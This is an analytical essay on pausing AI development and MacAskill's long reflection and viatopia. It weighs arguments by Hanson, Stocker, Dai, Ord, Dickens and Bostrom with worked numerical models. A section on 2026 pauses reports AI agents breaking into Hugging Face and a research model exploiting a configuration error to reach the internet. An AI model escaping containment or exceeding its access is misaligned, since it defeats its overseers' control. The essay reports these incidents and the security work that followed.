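People reflecting during a pause would also start without existential security. The risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics would keep accumulating, so the comparison with a few hours of thought in a long life would no longer apply. They would have roughly today's intelligence and knowledge, whereas MacAskill imagined a civilisation with vastly more of both. But a pause has to stop only one kind of technology, while the long reflection has to stop every irreversible step by anyone for as long as it lasts, so some of the objections below are much weaker against a short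 pause.

### Would it take a world government?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection is a terrible idea. He points out that irreversible change is common and usually nobody decides on it. Many people make similar small choices, and within a few decades the result is extremely hard to reverse. For example, no government voted for adult children to live hundreds of miles from their parents, but it would be very hard to move most of them back. To prevent changes like this for centuries, an authority would have to interfere in ordinary life far more than it would to prevent a nuclear war, and Hanson says it would deserve the name "world government".

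Ord could answer that he doesn't want to prevent such changes. He would restrict only the boldest steps, and he favours the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. When a commenter asked how anyone could stop unilateral action without a totalitarian state, MichaelA admitted that nobody has a detailed answer, but thought a world that had made itself safe from extinction would probably have solved much of the problem already. This is reasonable for engineered viruses, which a safe world would have to control anyway, but less convincing for gradual change. A long series of permitted steps could also add up to an irreversible change, and someone would have to decide when to intervene.

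Ord himself sees a related danger. He told Andy Fitch in an interview that people can't learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, because they couldn't recover from even one failure. Institutions that took this seriously might become overprotective without anyone noticing.

Hanson also fears that the reflection would never end. People who grew up in it would get used to a society that debated values and changed little else, and many would come to think this was ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. One commenter in an online discussion of Hanson's argument replied that most of human history was almost static by modern standards, and that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction.

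A more practical answer would be to set an end date and require a supermajority to extend it. But then anyone who wanted to do something reckless would only have to wait, so the reflection would provide less protection than intended.

### Can people make themselves safe without deciding too much?

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that the steps can't happen in the proposed order. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a global government or a single power with all the weapons, and people would want to reflect carefully before creating either. MacAskill suggests that the people reflecting may have enhanced their own intelligence, but they would have to discuss, among other questions, whether humans should change their nature.

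Ord accepts that people would need to lock in a few things to keep the rest open. He suggests making these commitments very difficult but not impossible to overturn, as constitutions do. This would work better for a treaty than for a monopoly on nuclear weapons, since whoever held the monopoly could refuse to give it up. Stocker is probably right that humanity would have made some momentous choices before the reflection began, but it could still leave many others open.

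His argument about incentives is harder to answer. Some 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for people more distant from them in time than the pyramid builders are from us. Any group might gain by breaking the agreement and leaving for the stars first, and the more likely this seems, the less reason the others have to wait.

A hypothetical example shows how easily the agreement could fail. Suppose each of twenty powers would gain 10 by breaking it first, 12 if everyone waited to the end, and nothing if another power broke it first. Each should wait only if it thinks the chance of at least one other power breaking the agreement is below 16.7 per cent. If each of the other nineteen has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one will is 17.4 per cent, so each power should break the agreement even though it would prefer everyone to wait. Stocker thinks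 only authoritarian institutions could prevent this.

Stocker himself offers the counter-argument that the reflection might be very short. He cites an estimate that all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10<sup>36</sup> computations, while a planet-sized computer could do 10<sup>42</sup> a second. It could therefore match all of human thought in a millionth of a second. He isn't satisfied with this answer, because people could still take a disastrous path while building the computer. He also doubts that philosophy is a problem computation alone can solve.

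### Would people think better or worse?

Stocker also doubts that philosophers would do better work in isolation from the pressures of their time. Aristotle may have defended slavery because he lived in a slave society, but the circumstances that weaken great works may also give them their strengths. Philosophers in the long reflection would also have their own society to defend.

Another critic predicts that the reflection could become a great stagnation. In war, trade and engineering, people who misunderstand the world suffer for it. Without that pressure, the critic argues, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or useful for shaming opponents. Without economic growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would put more effort into political manoeuvring and use moral arguments to attack their rivals. The critic cites Japan, which made no great advance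 that the critic knows of during its centuries of isolation.

Ord doesn't propose to stop economic growth, and the critic accepts that the reflection may not strictly require stopping it. But if people couldn't settle other star systems, growth would eventually reach a limit. At 2 per cent a year, an economy becomes about 50 times as large in two centuries, which is at least imaginable. In 10,000 years it would become about 10<sup>86</sup> times as large, while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Stagnation is therefore a much greater problem for MacAskill's 10,000 years than for a reflection of two or three centuries.

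Competition also corrects practical errors more than moral ones. A slave trader could lose his ship if he misjudged the weather, but he could get rich while being wrong about the morality of his trade. The critic replies that practical work teaches careful habits of thought that people can apply to ethics. Such habits may help, but the Romans crucified people even though they were excellent engineers.

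Arden Koehler, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, asked whether the reflection might end up looking like ordinary politics. Ord agreed that political debate today is far too poor. He wants conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, and he thinks reaching them would take a great deal of effort. He has some hope because hardly anyone is fighting over the ideal future now, so philosophers and writers can discuss it calmly. That may change once people realise they have the power to create that future.

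### Reflection or instinct

The proposal assumes that careful reflection generally improves people's values. In a 2018 exchange with Dai, the user cousin_it disagreed, arguing that reflection leads people in different directions and that instinct protects them from reflection's worst conclusions. Dai replied that instincts developed in a narrow range of situations. He imagined someone discovering that a computer game had accidentally evolved creatures that seemed conscious. She would have to decide whether she may shut it down, and whether it matters if she saves the game first but never means to resume it, or if an identical copy is running on the same machine. Leaving it running isn't a safe default, because that might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

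A commenter answered with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the wrong lies in irreversibly destroying something unique. Dai then imagined a creature that could study or destroy another creature, which was suffering terribly with no end in sight. The principle seemed to imply that the first creature should ignore the suffering and keep the second alive as a unique store of knowledge, which Dai found intuitively wrong.

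Dai therefore relied on an intuition about suffering to reject a theory about conscious computer games, even though he distrusted intuition on that subject. This seems reasonable, because suffering is familiar even when the creatures are not. It suggests that people should let reflection extend their values to new cases but be suspicious when it leads them to ignore something as basic as suffering. Over thousands of years, though, reflection could change those basic reactions too, and later generations might not notice that they had lost this safeguard. Safety could also change people's values. As another commenter has pointed out, many altruists form their values in response to urgent problems, and a safe world would have fewer such problems.

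### Would people end up agreeing?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres will still be near each other, whichever way they go, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. People today agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal, and partly because nobody has reflected for very long.

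How far people's views drift apart depends on whether anything pulls them together. Suppose that moral views lie on a line and everyone starts at the same point. At each stage of reflection, each person takes an independent random step, typically of size 1. After 10,000 stages, the spread (standard deviation) of their views is 100. If every stage also moves each person 1 per cent of the way back towards a common point, the spread never exceeds about 7. So even a weak pull can stop views from drifting apart indefinitely, but it doesn't make everyone agree, and the common point might be mistaken.

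If moral realism is true, better arguments for the correct view might lead people to agree on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think moral views are more likely to converge in that case, but they expect the truth to seem strange or even alien. People might accept it but not act on it. If moral beliefs always motivate people, some might prefer not to learn the truth.

Idealising subjectivists have less reason to expect agreement. Two people could both conclude that they should create as much happiness as possible and still disagree about which possible experiences are the happiest. If there is no fact that makes one of them right, reflection may never settle the question. People would also choose to reflect in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to their first intuitions.

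MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think past moral progress is strong evidence of future agreement. The people who judge modern values to be an improvement were themselves shaped by those values. Many reforms also happened because mistreated groups fought for them, but chickens can't fight for reform, and people may one day design digital minds that never complain.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's pessimism depends on their earlier claim that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If many different futures were almost as good as the best one, rough agreement would be enough. If the range is narrow, they put more hope in a minority that finds the right view and trades with everyone else. For example, people with ordinary tastes could have the Milky Way, while those who wanted to maximise total well-being took the other reachable galaxies.

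Such deals work less well when both sides want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes, such as worshipping different gods. Threats could also ruin them. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover gave up her share. MacAskill now estimates that the future, if humanity survives, has an expected value of 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, up from his previous estimate of below 1 per cent.

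In 2018, MacAskill said that if well-informed people still disagreed after a vast amount of time, he would be more suspicious of the idea that there was a right answer. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if people didn't converge, a long reflection could instead be used to find the best achievable compromise. But if reflection makes views drift apart, reflecting for longer could make a compromise harder to reach, and the endless reflection that Hanson fears becomes more likely.

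### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a more general goal, which he calls viatopia, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). It is a halfway stage at which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He compares it to a good education, which keeps a teenager's options open before she knows what she wants to do.

MacAskill doesn't want society to aim at a fixed utopia, because past utopias often look appalling to later generations. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time isn't enough. That approach gives people no way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom.

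A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives a more exact definition. A society is a viatopia if

expected value ≥ 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Suppose it is worth 100. A society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching it and a 40 per cent chance of a future worth 0 scores 60 and qualifies. If the worse future were instead worth −100, the society would score 60 − 40 = 20 and fail. A society certain to reach a pleasant future worth 40 would also fail.

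The long reflection is one possible kind of viatopia. MacAskill no longer wants to assume that this state must last a long time, because superintelligent AI could do a vast amount of thinking in a short time. His provisional list of what it might need includes material abundance, very low levels of catastrophic risk and public debate in which better arguments win over time.

This avoids several problems with a 10,000-year reflection. Growth could continue, and no one would have to maintain an agreement for 500 generations. But if AI did most of the thinking, people would have to trust its moral reasoning, which is the main difficulty with handing moral questions to AI.

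It would also be hard to know whether a society qualified, because the definition depends on how the future turns out. Two rich, safe societies that are fond of debate could both appear to have everything on MacAskill's list. But if AI assistants had made everyone in one of them slightly more selfish, only the other might be on track for a near-best future.

The list also includes keeping options open and making viatopian institutions hard to overturn. These two goals could conflict in the way Hanson fears. One reader of Forethought's newsletter thought that society should keep its options open forever and never treat any answer as final. By MacAskill's definition, such a society would be a viatopia only if never settling on an answer was worth, on average, at least half as much as the best feasible outcome.

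## Wei Dai and William MacAskill on how long to pause

Dai and MacAskill both want to slow the development of advanced AI. Dai thinks some problems need a pause of several decades, while MacAskill expects a much shorter pause to provide most of the benefit. They argued about this in the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025), where another reader later set out the three positions on handing moral questions to AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

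The post encouraged people who want to do as much good as possible to work on dangers that would remain even if AI never escaped human control, such as mass persuasion, extreme concentrations of power and the mistreatment of AI systems. Dai replied that the risk from one or more of these might stay unacceptably high without a long pause. He thought that protecting AI systems may require understanding consciousness, and that defending people against manipulation may require metaphilosophy, which could take decades at least, given the slow progress of metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. He also thought the economics of AGI might favour concentrated power so strongly that no good solution exists, however long the pause, and the only remedy would be not to build AGI.

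Dai wanted people to admit all this early. If a movement formed around these problems, its members' jobs and reputations would depend on having good answers, and they might resist the conclusion that AI development should wait.

MacAskill thought the aim should be to do as much expected good as possible, whether or not that fully solves a problem. He wants to slow the "software-only intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems would rapidly improve AI software without needing more or better chips. In particular, he favours a pause when AI reaches human level. He thinks the value of a slowdown grows at most with the logarithm of the time the explosion takes:

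value = a + b × log(time).

Under this rule, every doubling is worth the same. Stretching the explosion from six months to a year gains as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. MacAskill expects the early doubling to be worth more, because the gains must run out once a problem is completely solved, and because even a short pause would keep people from being taken by surprise. He also sees ways to make progress without a pause, such as getting AI to work on these problems months earlier, or agreeing that AI systems must obey the law so that nobody can use them to stage a coup.

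### Dai's curve

Dai answered with an example in which long pauses are worth much more. With x as the length of the pause in years, it compares

f(x) = 1 − 1/2<sup>1 + x/10</sup>

with f<sup>4</sup>. One way to read f is as the chance that people solve a single problem. It starts at one half, and each decade halves the remaining chance of failure. If people have to solve four such problems, and success on one doesn't affect the others, their chance of solving them all is f<sup>4</sup>.

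| Length of pause | One problem (f) | Four problems (f<sup>4</sup>) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 20 years | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 30 years | 0.94 | 0.77 |

A curve is concave where each extra year adds less than the one before, and convex where each adds more. The curve for one problem is concave throughout. The curve for four problems is convex for the first ten years and concave after that. For N problems, the curve is convex until the chance of solving each one passes 1 − 1/N, which happens after 20 years for eight problems and 30 years for sixteen.

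Dai doesn't need to believe in a convex curve, although MacAskill had suggested that he must. Even f, which is concave, gains far more from long pauses than the logarithmic rule allows. Extending a pause from six months to a year raises f by 1.6 percentage points, while extending it from ten years to twenty raises it by 12.5, nearly eight times as much. No other doubling raises f as much.

This also shows a gap in MacAskill's argument that the gains must run out. They run out for f too, since a probability can't exceed 1, but that limit only guarantees that the curve will flatten eventually, which could be after thirty years.

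Dai's result depends on the 10 in his formula, though. If each year, rather than each decade, halved the remaining chance of failure, the second six months would add about 10 percentage points, and going from ten years to twenty would add less than a twentieth of a point. Dai's example shows what follows if the problems take decades, but it gives no reason to think they do.

Dai said his original point didn't depend on the shape of the curve, and he is right if the aim is an acceptable level of risk. On his numbers, a 90 per cent chance of success would require a pause of about 23 years for one problem and 43 years for four. A six-month pause could be well worth the effort and still leave people much more likely to fail than to succeed.

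### If nobody knows how hard the problems are

MacAskill also appealed to the great uncertainty about how hard these problems are, which may be his best defence of the logarithmic rule. If someone thinks a problem is as likely to take between six months and a year as between ten and twenty years, and likewise for every other doubling, then each doubling of the pause adds the same amount to the chance of solving it, as the rule predicts.

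The history of philosophy is evidence against such even odds. People have worked on the foundations of ethics for more than two thousand years, and a problem that has lasted that long is unlikely to be solved in the next six months by the same kind of work. MacAskill could reply that the work will be different, because AI could do centuries of it in a few months. So the dispute about how long to pause is partly about whether AI can do philosophy, and whether anyone could tell if it can.

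Even if the odds are spread evenly across doublings, the rule fails when several problems must all be solved. If the time each problem needs is equally likely to fall in any of the ten doublings between one month and about 85 years, each doubling adds 10 percentage points to the chance of solving a single problem. With four independent problems, extending the pause from six months to a year adds 1.2 points to the chance of solving them all, while extending it from ten years to twenty adds 16.

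This result depends on two assumptions, both open to doubt. The first is that the four problems are independent. If a single insight into what makes philosophical reasoning good would solve all four, they would behave like one problem and the logarithmic rule would apply again. Dai's examples overlap somewhat, since consciousness and manipulation both depend on progress in philosophy, but concentration of power looks like a different kind of problem.

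The other assumption is that solving three problems out of four is worth nothing. Dai had in mind cases where one failure loses most of the future's value, as might happen if everyone lived well but mistreated billions of conscious machines. If each solved problem were instead worth a quarter of the total, the expected value of a pause would be proportional to f, and adding more problems wouldn't favour longer pauses.

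MacAskill's point about ease still matters when deciding what to campaign for. On the curve for one problem, a one-year pause adds 3.3 percentage points to the chance of success and a twenty-year pause adds 37.5. Campaigning for the longer pause is therefore better if that campaign is more than about one-eleventh as likely to succeed as a campaign for the shorter one. With four problems, the threshold is about one twenty-eighth. People's estimates of the campaigns' relative chances could easily differ by more than that, so two people who agreed on every philosophical question might still campaign for different pauses. A short pause might also make a longer one easier to get.

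### Cleverer people and a turning point

Dai gave two more reasons why long pauses could be worth much more than short ones. The first is that he would combine a pause with enhancing human intelligence. Each group of enhanced people could greatly speed up work on the remaining problems once they matured.

If enhancement means changing embryos or children, a ten-year pause would end before any of them had finished school. Suppose the first group started work in year 25 and doubled the speed of research. A twenty-year pause would gain nothing from them, but a forty-year pause would produce as much research as fifty-five years at the original speed. If enhancement worked, this would be a strong reason for a long pause, but enhancement would also be a large moral gamble. Ord lists redesigning human biology among the steps that should wait until after the long reflection, whereas Dai would use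 a form of it to get the thinking done.

The second reason is that humanity might reach a turning point, where it has learned just enough to make a good decision about AI, such as to keep pausing until the risk is acceptable. The last bit of progress before that point would be enormously valuable. If reaching it took three years, a two-year pause would be barely better than a one-year pause, but a three-year pause would be far better than either.

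But nobody knows how far away such a point is. If it could as easily be eight months as fifteen years, this argument supports short pauses about as well as long ones. It also suggests that a short pause could help by giving people time to see that they need a longer one.

### One remedy for several problems

Toby Ord, commenting on the same post, gave an example that explains why it helps to work on several dangers at once. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90 per cent chance that people waste most of the value of the future anyway. The chance of a future close to the best is

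0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Eliminating either danger would raise this to 10 per cent. Halving both would probably be easier and would raise it to 30.25 per cent (0.55 × 0.55).

Halving only one of the dangers would bring the chance to 5.5 per cent, so most of the gain comes from halving the second as well. MacAskill also considered unequal dangers, with a 90 per cent risk of takeover and a 50 per cent loss of value from everything else. These figures leave the future with 5 per cent of its potential value. Removing the takeover risk raises that to 50 per cent, while halving both dangers raises it only to 41 per cent. He still thought halving both was probably easier than removing the takeover risk.

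Ord was arguing for dividing effort between problems, and his example doesn't mention a pause. The example supports a pause if pausing reduces many risks together, as Dickens claims in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*. His list of problems includes misuse of AI, the treatment of animals, the welfare of AI systems, permanent mass unemployment, coups and moral error. He argues that any one of these could ruin the future even if people solved the others, so working on them one by one is less promising than it looks. A moratorium on superintelligence would give people more time to work on all of them and on technical alignment.

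If eight independent problems each have a 90 per cent chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving them all is 43 per cent. Guaranteeing a solution to one of them raises that to 48 per cent, while halving the chance of failure on every one raises it to 66 per cent. A pause might not halve every chance of failure, though, because time doesn't solve a problem unless somebody works on it. And if a government used its enforcement powers to stay in office, the pause would make coups and concentrated power more likely.

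Dickens also objects that research plans for these problems rarely mention a pause, even to reject it. One commenter, apparently Dai, said he had made a version of this argument to MacAskill and got no reply.

### When to stop, and what

If a pause began when AI reached human level instead of now, AI systems could do much of the research during it. A commenter on Dickens's essay favoured waiting for roughly that reason, and wanted more attention to preventing concentrations of power when the pause comes. Waiting makes sense if the AI's help with moral questions is trustworthy. Dai doubts that it would be, and asked MacAskill what should happen if leaders can't or shouldn't trust the results.

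Pausing development wouldn't stop people from using existing AI systems, which could still corrupt their values. During a twenty-year pause at human-level AI, a generation could grow up taking moral advice from systems at least as persuasive as those that have already beaten champion debaters. A pause would slow the arrival of new and stranger technologies, which would help with some of Dai's routes to corruption, but it would do little about persuasion unless it also limited what existing assistants may do.

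The strictest proposal is an immediate and binding worldwide moratorium on powerful AI until people have solved moral philosophy. Its supporters argue that intent alignment isn't enough because a small moral error becomes an atrocity when the tool is powerful enough. For example, someone with mistaken values could use an obedient superintelligence to impose them on everyone.

The argument explains why the stakes rise with the power of the technology, but ending the moratorium only once ethics is solved is a problem because philosophers have no agreed test for that. The moratorium might never end, or it might end when whoever was in charge announced that their own view was correct. Dai's standard of an acceptable level of risk is looser and perhaps more workable, although people would still have to agree on what was acceptable. A narrower ban could cover only systems that are general, autonomous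 and cleverer than people, and still allow specialised tools for medicine or engineering. That would make a long wait less harmful, though Nick Bostrom's model of delay shows that some harm would remain.

Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, doubts that a realistic pause would help much. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, he objects that many campaigners treat human control as good and AI control as bad, although people in full control could also create suffering on an enormous scale. He cites the researcher Brian Tomasik, who puts the chance that human-controlled AGI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI at only 52 per cent.

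This objection is stronger against pausing for control than against pausing for moral reasons, since people who want a moral pause share Vinding's low opinion of present values. But it also challenges the assumption, built into all the curves above, that more time makes a good outcome more likely. If people's prejudices hardened during a thirty-year pause, f would slope downwards.

### The pauses of 2026

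In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. AI agents that it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold, while smaller runs, other research and product work continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes outside estimates that investigating the break-in used $4 million to $15 million of computing, but nobody outside the company knows the full cost.

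OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no incident prompted the delay.

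| Company | What stopped | Length | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | Better monitoring, alignment and containment |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Better security and alignment |

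None of these reasons was moral in Dai's sense. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says that Anthropic wanted its model to fit human values more closely, but this seems to paraphrase "alignment". A company can make its AI fit people's values without asking whether those values are right, or whether the AI is changing them.

A few hours after Anthropic's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published the essay that came closest to giving a moral reason. It called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes their warning that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They accept that alignment isn't enough, and they want to preserve human agency. But they fear that people will lose control of AI, whereas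 Dai also fears what will happen to people's judgement while they still have control.

The pauses were also much shorter than those under debate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A twenty-year pause would be about 170 times as long. On Dai's curve for four problems, a six-week halt to all AI development would raise the chance of success from 6.25 to about 6.45 per cent. Anthropic stopped only one part of its own work, and UA.News reports that the company's smaller research projects continued.

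Another advantage of a security pause over a moral one is that engineers can test whether it has worked. During the eleven-day pause in September, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside organisations had found other weaknesses in a pilot review and hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs. Even so, engineers can observe whether an agent reaches the internet, and nobody could run a similar test after a pause of that length for moral philosophy.

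### From weeks to decades

Calls for a broader slowdown became more common in 2026. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* discusses a letter that asked people to prepare for a possible slowdown. In September, Amodei urged AI companies, including his own, to slow down, although he had once said it was impossible to stop the technology because rival countries wouldn't stop. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raised the suspicion that the companies were making a strategic retreat. Their motives matter for a long pause because a company that slows down when it suits its business may speed up again for the same reason.

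Amodei has since asked for laws that would bind everyone. One would let the US government halt the development of a model too powerful to contain. Another would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train the next ones. Anthropic is starting with a voluntary wait of 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

These waits are meant to keep people in control, but they could also give MacAskill roughly what he wants. If an intelligence explosion would otherwise take six months and pass through two or three generations of models, a wait of 60 to 90 days after each would stretch it to about a year. Companies could continue some research with older models during the waits, so the real delay would probably be shorter. The law would do very little for Dai, who would need dozens of such waits to get even a decade of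 delay.

A longer pause needs much stronger enforcement. Years before Altman and Brockman called for limits, they and their colleague Ilya Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and might fail even then (*Governance of superintelligence*). In November 2026, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on training the most advanced models, the entrepreneur Max Hodak made the same objection, warning of "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

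In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argues that American voters want a pause on AI itself and that governments could enforce one more simply by targeting chips. He campaigns for a pause, so his reading of the election isn't neutral. But there are signs of political interest. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the midterms made AI safety laws more likely, and that Amodei supports a bill to track advanced chips sold abroad. A volunteer commenting on Dickens's essay claimed to have persuaded a member of Congress to support a ban on superintelligence, though only quietly so far.

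Watching large data centres is much less intrusive than watching everyone who owns a computer. How long that would be enough depends on how fast AI becomes cheaper to build. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 of today's chips, and better methods and hardware halve this number every year. After a one-year pause, a secret project would still need the equivalent of 50,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. After twenty years it would need less than one, and enforcement would require the kind of surveillance Hodak fears. If the ban also slowed research so that the number halved only every four years, the project would still need about 3,000 chips after twenty years, and inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding them.

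## Nick Bostrom's model of what delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence might be able to cure the diseases and stop the ageing that kill most of them, so a pause lasting decades could result in billions of preventable deaths even if it went exactly as planned. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may become available if the patient waits, but the patient may die first.

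Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that preventing human extinction matters enormously for the sake of future generations. In this model, he takes the person-affecting view and counts only people already alive. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told critics that he wouldn't defend this view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible one.

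### Where the 97 per cent comes from

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

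(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

One commenter pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model only shows the effect on life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that there may be reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance. This is a fair defence, but it means nobody should quote the 97 per cent as a risk worth taking.

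The average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and almost any risk of extinction would be too high.

### When to launch

If safety research gradually makes a launch less dangerous, people also have to choose when to launch. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 0.025) and m<sub>1</sub> the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.0007). Let p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and r the rate at which that risk falls.

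Someone who survives a successful launch can expect 1/m<sub>1</sub> more years of life. Waiting a little longer reduces the risk at a rate of r × p, and each unit of reduced risk is worth 1/m<sub>1</sub> years. People also live through the wait itself, at a rate of one year per year. Against this, they die at the rate m<sub>0</sub> while they wait, and each death forfeits an expected (1 − p)/m<sub>1</sub> years. The gains and losses balance when

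1 + rp/m<sub>1</sub> = m<sub>0</sub>(1 − p)/m<sub>1</sub>.

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r).

Bostrom's Appendix A gives the length of the wait instead. With p<sub>0</sub> as the risk at the start, it is

t = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)].

The two formulas agree, because the second is the time a risk of p<sub>0</sub> takes to fall to the level given by the first. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years to fall that far.

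| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress in reducing it is neither very fast nor very slow. Fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to proceed, while very slow progress barely reduces it as people die waiting. A commenter noticed that one of Bostrom's published figures is wrong. For a 95 per cent risk falling by 1 per cent a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

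In the main example, launching immediately gives an expected 700 years of life, waiting 9.4 years gives about 910, and waiting 30 years gives only about 670. On these assumptions, launching today with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone on Earth is better than waiting 30 years for the risk to fall to 2 per cent, because more than half of the people now alive would die during the wait.

### Does the model exaggerate the cost of waiting?

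Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year probably overstates how many people would die during a wait of a decade or two. It would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the real number. The real rate, about 0.76 per cent a year, is compatible with an average of 40 remaining years because most people are fairly young and will die much later. Using a constant rate makes many of those deaths happen earlier. If the real rate stayed constant, the wait in the main example would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. The right figure is between the two, since the people now alive would age during the wait and die at a higher rate.

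Better medicine would also reduce the harm of waiting. If ordinary research doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the wait in the same example would be about 15 years. Bostrom suggests that postponing the launch by 50 years might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90 per cent, but a commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a slowdown is. The omission matters because a pause on superintelligence could still allow specialised medical AI. Bostrom doubts that such systems would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

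His other refinements change the main example less. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years, and if additional years also become less valuable the longer someone lives, it rises to 8.4. The same changes matter far more when the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year. Added in the same order, they take the wait from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years. Moral philosophy tends to progress slowly, so a pause for moral reasons may fall in the range where the model's results are least stable.

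Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. Giving their interests extra weight would therefore shorten the wait.

### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help them. Progress would slow after a year or so, once they had solved the easier problems. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models tests that reveal how dangerous a system is, so that people can launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

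MacAskill's proposal to pause at human-level AI has similar timing. But for moral questions, the burst of progress would have to come from AI that is good at philosophy, and nobody has a test of moral understanding that could serve the same purpose as Bostrom's safety tests.

### A catastrophe that kills nobody

In Bostrom's model, a catastrophe means that people die. If everyone survives the launch and AI then gradually corrupts their values, the launch still counts as a complete success.

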